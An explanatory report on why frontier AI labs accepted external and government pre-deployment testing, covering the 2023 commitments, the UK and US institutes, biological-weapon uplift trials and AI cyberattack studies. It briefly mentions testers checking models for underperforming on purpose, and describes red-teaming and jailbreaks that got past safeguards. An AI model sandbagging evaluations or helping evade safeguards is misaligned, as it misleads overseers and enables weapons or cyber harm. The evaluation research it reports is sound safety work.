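# The AI safety and ethics concerns that led frontier labs to accept external testing in 2024

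## What external testing is and what had been promised by the end of 2023

External testing is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for the company that built it. In 2024 several leading companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to let government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test new models before their public release. No law in either country required them to do so. The companies had been making similar promises since mid-2023, but those promises were looser than ministers and newspapers suggested.

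### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the summer of 2023, but it is no longer near the frontier today.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It can be as simple as a multiple-choice test or as elaborate as a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with the model's help. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers try to make the model produce harmful output or show a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind (2023) described it as taking the role of an adversary and running simulated attacks, along with some open-ended exploration. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, a submission to the US government, cautions that if red-teamers cannot draw dangerous information out of a model, they have not shown that the model lacks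 it.

Internal testing is done by the developer's own staff, but it is easily confused with external testing. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised that "independent" experts would red-team its high-risk systems. For its applications, this meant experts independent of the product team, who could still be Microsoft employees. The company promised experts from outside Microsoft only for new and highly capable models that it might train itself.

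Pre-deployment testing is testing done before a model's public release, by either insiders or outsiders. The timing matters because a bad result can still change or delay the release. It matters most for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

### Who the testers are and what they get to see

A government institute has its own staff and budget, and it can draw on knowledge that companies lack. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private firms do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

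A contracted evaluator is a firm or non-profit that the developer invites to test its models and often pays. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI (2023) gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The terms give the developer a good deal of control. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers its assessors payment regardless of the result, but they sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

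Independent researchers, mostly at universities, choose their own questions and usually work with publicly available models. One example is Stanford's HELM project, which scores many companies' models on a common set of measures. Independent researchers are freer to publish, but they tend to get less access to a model, and to get it after release. Few outside testers in 2023 had sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources, all of which IAPS (2024), a policy research group, argued they need.

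External testers can be given different levels of access to a model. With the public product, they use the same chatbot or programming interface as any customer, with the developer's safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests) switched on. This shows what an ordinary user could get, but when the model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it would have been able to fulfill it. To find out, they need a version with reduced safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

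Testers can also be given deeper access, either to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model) or to the reasoning it writes out before answering. In 2025, OpenAI by default gave testers models in the form intended for the public. It gave more access when it judged that a test needed it, and let several organisations read GPT-5's reasoning so that they could detect the model underperforming on purpose. In separate work with the UK institute, OpenAI supplied helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards.

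In 2023 the British government was asking for much less. Clifford told MPs that it did not want the weights of models that companies kept on their own servers. At a minimum, it wanted testers to have the same form of access the public would have, such as a chatbot if the developer planned to release a chatbot, or the full model if it planned to give that away. This is a sensible minimum, but testing a model with its safeguards in place shows little about what would happen if someone later got around them.

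### The promises of summer 2023

In June 2023, Anthropic urged the US government to require external red-teaming before the release of advanced AI systems, in a submission summarised in its *Charting a path to AI accountability*. The testing could be done by a central body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, or by researchers with access to the companies' interfaces. Anthropic said that good external red-teaming had to exist before the government required it, and at the time almost everyone who knew how to do it worked inside the labs. It also warned that outside audits could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses.

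What followed in July was voluntary. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to "internal and external red-teaming" of models, with particular attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, including lower barriers to making weapons
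- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of giving models tools, up to the control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies also agreed to publish reports on significant new models. These would include safety evaluation results, but results on dangerous capabilities only as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. The summary in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* stated more plainly that testing would happen before release, with independent experts doing part of it.

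The promises of external testing left each company to design its own testing regime and draw on outside experts as it saw fit. Companies were to share information with governments but were not obliged to let them test models. The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and named GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples of released models. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release its best model without the commitments applying to it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a version from September, closed that gap by comparing each new model with the signing company's own most advanced one.

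### Bletchley

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. In November, Clifford told MPs that officials were still negotiating "hugely complex" access agreements with the three labs.

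Before the summit the government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in writing, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collects the replies of seven. These replies are the best evidence of what companies were willing to commit to publicly. OpenAI described the outside experts who had red-teamed GPT-4 and the early access it had given ARC, but it did not promise to give the British government a model before release. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* lists tests by ARC and by Stanford, and a contract with a third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. It contains no promise about future models. Microsoft (2023) repeated its July pledge of independent experts and, in its account of red-teaming, named no government among them. Google DeepMind came closest to promising government access. It said it was working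 with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers" and was providing such access to one of its leading models, but it did not commit to doing the same for every model it might release later.

On 2 November the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the companies in a closed session on testing. The session produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on testing the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged a growing role in seeing that models are externally evaluated before and after release, and planned to invest in the capacity to run those evaluations. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and conducting safety tests, which a company can do with its own staff. The text does not contain the word "access", and no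 company committed to hand over any model to anyone by any date.

The government described the same session in stronger terms elsewhere. The statement recognised the importance of collaboration, but the web page that introduces it, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describes an agreement to collaborate. In its summary of the whole summit, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the outcome a "landmark agreement". A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers went further and welcomed commitments from the companies to work with the new British institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models".

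The companies' public statements that day were warmer than their policies but no more specific. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launch and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither mentioned handing over a model.

Clifford told the committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before release. When an MP asked whether they had agreed to full access, he referred her to the statement and said it showed they had agreed to access consistent with testing for extreme risks. The statement contains no such clause. He did acknowledge that the agreement was not binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

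Companies may well have given firmer assurances in the summit meetings or in unpublished draft contracts. Outsiders had only the government's account to rely on, and they mostly accepted it. The headline of Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) is typical. Even Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who attended the summit and worried about the power of a few large firms, praised the testing "commitments".

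The difference began to matter in spring 2024, when critics accused leading labs of breaking their word after press reports that the labs had not let the UK institute test new models before release. The critics had a case if the government's account was right, but the text from the session contained hardly any promise to break. The labs still bear some blame, because a company that hears ministers tell Parliament about its commitments has some duty to correct them if they are wrong. Given this discrepancy, nobody can confidently date the labs' consent to government testing from Bletchley.

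### The two institutes

Bletchley's more solid result was two public bodies that could do the testing. The UK AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, gave the MPs two reasons for it: companies rushing to market should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of evaluation was too new to do without public money. The institute had £100 million over two financial years and a promise of the same level of funding until the end of the decade. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

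The United States announced its AI Safety Institute the same week, and Sunak presented the two institutes as a joint decision with Vice President Kamala Harris. The US institute was part of NIST, which President Biden's executive order on AI had just directed to write guidelines for red-teaming. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was called CAISSI.

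The UK AI Safety Institute was quicker to set out its plans. It had about two dozen researchers when it published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* in February 2024. It planned to test whether models help people to misuse chemistry and biology or to mount cyberattacks, how models affect individuals and society, and what models can do when they act semi-autonomously online, including whether they can copy themselves or deceive people. It would also test how well safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. Its methods included automated question sets, expert red-teaming and tests of AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools with little supervision. It also planned to study uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine.

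The institute said it could not test every released model, so it would choose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model was. It would keep its methods confidential and publish only some results. It said it was "not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe, and companies would still decide whether to release their models.

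In spring 2024 the institute tried out part of this programme on five models that were already publicly available, and published the results without naming the models. It tested their chemical and biological knowledge, cyberattack skills, ability to act as agents, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse.

Outside testers need a lab's permission to test an unreleased model, but not a public one. Firmer terms for testing unreleased models came only after the Seoul commitments of May 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute in August. Which worries made outside testing seem necessary, and how much do they explain why the labs agreed to it?

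## Help with biological and chemical weapons

When companies promised in July 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities, the first risks listed were biological, chemical and radiological. The worry was that a chatbot might help people build weapons they could not have built before. Two research teams tried to measure this for biological weapons in early 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect. But their trials were too small to rule out a worrying effect, and governments held some of the knowledge needed for a better test.

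### The argument

Biological attacks are very rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a January 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the think tank RAND, cites a database of terrorist attacks over fifty years. Only 36 of the 209,706 attacks, about 0.02%, involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin and failed, according to the study, because its members did not understand the bacterium that produces it.

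A chatbot might close that gap in knowledge. But it would raise the risk only if it gave people help they could not easily get elsewhere, and if lacking that help was what had stopped them. The fact that chatbots sometimes produce alarming text does not establish either condition. The worst answers in RAND's exercise mostly repeated what anyone could find online.

For this reason, researchers measure uplift. They randomly assign people to do the same task with either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then compare the results.

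OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) distinguishes two dangers. A model could give more people access to known threats, or it could help someone create a new one. OpenAI tested only for the first because it expected that danger to arrive sooner.

### Two trials in January 2024

Mouton and colleagues used two models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of the models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

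Eight experts, four judging the biology and four the operation, then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the biology and operation scores, which is the square root of their product, so that a strong operation could not make up for very weak biology. One team that scored 4.5 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology got 2.4 overall, compared with 2.9 under an ordinary average.

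Teams with a chatbot scored slightly worse on average than teams without one (3.30 versus 3.52). The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No plan reached a satisfactory score.

The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. RAND added three more teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. The third, a team of jailbreaking specialists, scored highest at 5.24. However, only four experts scored its plan, which did not go through a round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Its members seem to have succeeded in biology by reading scientific papers carefully, with little help from the chatbot.

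One of the two chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore tested models with their safeguards on.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals.

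Each participant did five written tasks covering the stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of an agent. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could assemble the answers into a usable plan.

Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students, perhaps partly because chatbots write long answers. GPT-4 did not save people time or make their answers more inventive. OpenAI considered an accuracy score of at least 8 concerning, and on almost every task more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

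### What 25 people per arm can show

The limits of OpenAI's trial follow from its size. Suppose that scores within each arm have a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. The average of 25 scores then has a standard error of σ/√25, or 0.2σ. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of

√(0.2² + 0.2²) × σ ≈ 0.28σ.

In a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 0.55σ. But observed differences scatter around the true one, so if the true effect were exactly 0.55σ, the trial would detect it only half the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detection, and for that the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

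(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.28σ ≈ 0.8σ.

That is a big effect, because the average person with GPT-4 would outscore about 79% of the people without it. A trial of this size would miss an effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

Unlike this textbook case, OpenAI's tests were one-sided, which lowers the detectable effect to about 0.7σ. But OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons to limit false alarms. If it corrected for all fifty combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups, the detectable effect rises to about 1.1σ. According to a footnote in the study, a single uncorrected test of total accuracy would have given a significant result.

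OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that the trial could detect "only very large effect sizes". It also argued that standard statistical practice guards more against false alarms than missed effects, and that safety testing should do the reverse because a missed danger can do far more harm. Its headline claim that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" was less careful, because a non-significant result from a small trial does not rule out a larger effect. If the biologists' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the data would have been compatible with a true gain of about 1.7 points, nearly twice what OpenAI observed.

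A larger trial could have detected smaller effects, but halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many participants. OpenAI also had a reason to keep the number down, since the participants in every trial of this kind learn something about biological weapons.

RAND's exercise was even smaller, comparing four teams with eight. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 0.46 points and a 95% interval from roughly a 1.2-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. Even a 0.8-point gain would have raised the average plan's score only to about 4.3 out of 9, which is still "problematic" on RAND's scale. The RAND result is therefore the more reassuring of the two, at least for 2023 chatbots with their safeguards on.

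### How much the models knew

In tests it published in May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked five public models more than 600 unpublished questions written by experts. The questions covered basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Of the three sets of results published in early 2024, only AISI's covered chemistry in any depth.

For comparison, AISI gave questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as these experts, and one did better on some advanced topics. Others made up function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

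The human baseline came from only two experts for the basic biology questions and three for advanced chemistry. The marking was also imperfect, because AISI used a language model as the grader. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.8 between human markers. Most of the disagreements were over partly correct answers, and the grader passed an answer that people had marked wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. The broad finding of expert-level knowledge is therefore sound, but small differences between models mean little.

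AISI's test showed that anyone could get, almost at once, answers about as good as those a specialist might take an hour to research. AISI's staff also got past the models' safeguards with simple jailbreaks. The test did not measure uplift, since nobody used a model to complete a task.

### Plans, public information and skilled hands

These results do not establish whether chatbots made an attack more likely. Both January trials scored written work, and Mouton and colleagues expected the laboratory stage to be harder than the planning, so a high score should not be read as a measure of danger. But nobody had yet published a sizeable trial of the laboratory stage, so the danger could not be assumed to be small.

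Another objection, which OpenAI's own results support, is that the information is already public. Participants found detailed instructions online more easily than the company had expected, and OpenAI concluded that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise. Tests that compare a model with the internet already account for this objection, since they count only what the model adds. If OpenAI is right about the obstacle, however, testers in 2024 were measuring the wrong ability, because a model that can guide someone through a failing experiment would matter more than one that can summarise a protocol.

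The hardest objection to answer is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and doing, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing at a glance whether they are healthy. One reply is that a chatbot can help with problems as they come up, and newer models can analyze a photograph of the cells. Another is that machines may do the handling. OpenAI pointed to "cloud labs", which carry out experiments ordered over the internet. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. This was a single routine procedure in a well-equipped laboratory, but it shows that some of the handwork can be automated.

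### Why company staff were not enough

The case for government testers rests on knowledge that a company cannot get by hiring biologists or, as OpenAI did, a consultancy. To test a model properly, someone has to know which problems defeated past weapons programmes, ask about them, and recognise a correct answer. Some of that knowledge is classified. An employee without security clearance may be unable to tell whether the method in a confident, detailed reply would work, and should not test it by experiment. Matt Clifford made the same general point to MPs in 2023.

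The January trials did not have this kind of help. Mouton and colleagues mentioned calls for red-teamers with security clearances but used neither cleared staff nor classified information. In May, AISI said it was working with government experts to test the capabilities most relevant to national security and running its own uplift trials.

Testers have also published only part of their work. OpenAI withheld its tasks and most of its marking scheme for fear of spreading dangerous information. Even AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its December 2025 survey of two years of testing, left out the details of high-risk tasks. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

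Outside scientists cannot repeat a company's biological and chemical weapons tests, as they could an experiment in most fields, because they cannot see the questions. A government tester is therefore the closest thing to a second opinion. The public still has to trust the reported result, but the government at least does not profit from the model's release.

The US government at first left testing to the companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, as Mouton and colleagues describe it, required companies with the most advanced systems to test whether those systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons. The companies had to report the findings to the government, which did not have to make them public. Government testing of unreleased models came later in 2024, and the two institutes included biology when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

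### What later trials found

Few people now dispute that the models have the relevant knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models scored up to 60% higher than its PhD-level baseline on open-ended questions, and almost twice as high as the experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong.

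Models' help with work at a computer is also well established. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. AISI asked people with no scientific background to write laboratory protocols in virology. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, so if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with a model would be about 34%. The effect is large and, unlike those of January 2024, clearly distinguishable from zero.

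Results in the laboratory have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

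Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%; p = 0.759). The group with models had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%) and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times, and a value below 1 would mean that models hindered people.

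Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports the view that people learn this kind of work by watching it. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences.

Even with 153 people, the trial had the same statistical problem as earlier studies. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The pooled estimate is more useful, because it makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely. It doesn't rule out such an effect for the models of late 2026, or for people who already have laboratory experience. AISI has reported that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has not published comparison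 figures.

It is also unclear how much extra danger a given uplift would bring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Developers' verdicts and safeguards

Developers have become more worried than the laboratory results alone would suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had already found the question of new weapons difficult to judge in June, when it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

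The cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic has disclosed also involve trained people. In September 2026 it described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for advanced biology that might help with weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and such work can lead to vaccines. The cases are weak evidence of attempted attacks, but they suggest that trials with novices leave out an important group. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists also gained more than the students, although they had the less restricted model.

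Labs now rely heavily on safeguards to limit these risks. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public gets Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology, while vetted biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. Such restrictions also block legitimate science. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

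Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filtering had lasted eleven months. Outside tests have still found that safeguards are improving. AISI needed ten minutes to break the biological safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later.

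The meaning of uplift is changing as well. In November 2026 the developer Reflection tested whether its new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, whereas the 2024 trials used the internet alone as the baseline. The new comparison is a fair way to measure how much one more release adds to the risk, but if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing. Reflection's trial was also too small to give a significant result and involved no laboratory work, the same two weaknesses as in the January 2024 trials.

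Researchers still have not agreed on the level at which uplift becomes dangerous. OpenAI raised that problem in 2024, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's newest model. In one of Anthropic's exercises, no report by a team using Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

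## Help with cyberattacks

In July 2023, companies promised to test for a list of dangers, the second of which was cyber skills. These are easier to measure than help with weapons, because a tester can have a model attack an isolated computer system and see whether it gets in. Models achieved modest results in 2024, but by December 2026 they could take over a well-secured test network without human help.

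One worry was that models would make human attackers faster, for example by writing their code or fraudulent emails. The other was that models would carry out attacks by themselves, so that the number of attacks no longer depended on the number of people able to mount them. In 2024 the main evidence on the first worry came from companies' records of how hackers had used their models, while the evidence on the second came from experiments.

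### State hackers and chatbots

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts.

Much of the groups' use of the model was for office tasks. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, used it to research satellites and radar. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for foreign experts on the country, asked about publicly known software flaws and drafted text probably meant for deceptive emails. The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm also wrote such emails, including one that posed as an international development agency, and asked how to avoid detection. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon asked for help with scripts and translation, while Salmon Typhoon used the model much like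 a search engine. The model refused when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious.

Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models, and no particularly new techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for cyberattacks. Earlier red-teaming of GPT-4 with outside security experts had produced similar findings.

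The account is plausible, but the records behind it have gaps. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups at the time, and a group that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would not have appeared in OpenAI's records. The records also contained people's requests but no measure of how much time the answers saved them. Only the companies could read the records, so no one else could check whether "limited" was accurate.

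### Agents and known flaws

The best-known experiments on the second worry are in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2024). The group tested ten models on isolated websites containing 15 security flaws in total. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the flaws in at least one of five tries, GPT-3.5 exploited one, and the eight open models exploited none. GPT-4 had detailed instructions and public documents about hacking, and without them its success rate fell to 13%.

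The group's next experiment used flaws in real software. A "one-day" flaw is publicly known but not yet fixed on a particular system, which is common because many owners install updates late. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws, nearly all from a public database, and rebuilt the affected systems in isolation. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the published description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Nine other models and two standard scanning tools exploited none, although the researchers could not run the scanners on some of the flaws.

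GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that had become public after its training data ended, so it cannot simply have memorised how to exploit them.

The 87% again counts a success in any of five tries. In single tries GPT-4 succeeded 40% of the time. If every flaw had the same 40% chance of falling on each try, five tries would succeed

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

of the time, so the two figures describe much the same performance. An attacker needs only one success, which makes the higher figure the relevant one unless the failed tries set off an alarm. The researchers put the cost at $8.80 per successful attack, against $25 for a human expert, on the assumption that the expert would need half an hour.

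In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, the security specialist Rohlf (2024) objected that the first study had no comparison with existing automated tools, which find the same kinds of flaw by trying many possibilities. He also pointed to the less publicised result that the agent found one harmless flaw when the researchers tried it on about 50 live websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained.

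Rohlf's objection to the second study was more damaging. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found that entries in an official database linked to public attack code for 11 of the flaws. GPT-4 might therefore have looked up the attacks instead of working them out. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the flaw descriptions but no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public code contained.

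The drop from 87% to 7% is consistent with both sides of this dispute. Fang and colleagues took it to mean that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But an agent also needs the description to know which attack code to search for, so the same drop would occur if Rohlf is right. Testing the agent on all 15 flaws with the description but no web access would have distinguished between the two explanations. Outsiders could not easily run this test because the researchers published neither their instructions to the model nor their code. OpenAI had asked them to keep the instructions private.

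Rohlf was right that the study did not show GPT-4 inventing attacks. But a cheap program that finds published attack code and runs it correctly would still be useful to criminals, because many systems go without updates.

The group soon made progress on the harder problem of finding flaws. In June, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) described a system in which one agent planned the work and sent others to try different kinds of attack. Without being given descriptions of the flaws, the team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent designs on 14 real flaws. The gain came from organising the agents better, so a test of a model with simple tools can underestimate what users will later get it to do.

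### Capture-the-flag tests

In its May 2024 tests, AISI used a more standard method, the capture-the-flag challenge. Someone hides a short piece of text, the "flag", where the solver can reach it only by completing a security task. The flag is the same every time, so a computer can mark the answer, which avoids the disagreements over partly correct answers that affected AISI's biology tests.

AISI tested the five public models on 83 challenges written for secondary-school students and 12 written for university students. The models could run code and edit files, and had specialist software for the harder problems. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three tries. The best models solved more than half of the school-level challenges. On the university-level set, they made progress on only one type of problem, working out what a compiled program does.

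Both sets were public, so the solutions might have leaked into the models' training data. To check, AISI had experts write ten new challenges and kept them private. The models did about as well on these, and AISI concluded that leaked answers were unlikely to explain the results. The check was sensible, but ten problems could expose only heavy memorisation, because the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

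AISI found that the best public models struggled with student exercises in the same spring that GPT-4 appeared to break 87% of a set of real software systems. The published descriptions, which told the GPT-4 agent what was wrong with each system, probably explain much of the difference.

### Government testers and the timing of tests

AISI acknowledged that educational puzzles might miss the skills that matter most in an attack, and was already building longer, more realistic tests with the government's national security experts. Government agencies investigate real break-ins, including ones that victims never make public, so they know which steps tend to stop an attacker. A government can also build a private test range, which is a network of computers that imitates a real target. It can test rival companies' models on that range for years without the solution leaking into training data.

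Still, the case for government testers is weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A large private industry already breaks into computer systems with the owners' permission, and AI companies can hire these firms. For instance, the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Government testers mostly add independence and a consistent comparison across companies.

The timing of a test matters more for cyber skills than for most others, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A company checking its own software for flaws and a criminal looking for a way in may ask a model for the same thing. A model that refused both would be safer but much less useful to defenders. Safeguards were also weaker outside biology. AISI needed five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes to break its safeguards against another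 kind of harmful request.

Testing a model before release gives defenders time. The developer can restrict who gets the model, and software makers can fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. After release, attackers can use the model immediately, while fixes take time to reach every machine. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a test of a closed model is also a forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download.

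Both institutes later included cyber tasks in their pre-deployment tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

### From student exercises to hardened networks

AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed half of them. Earlier that year, a model had for the first time completed an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks.

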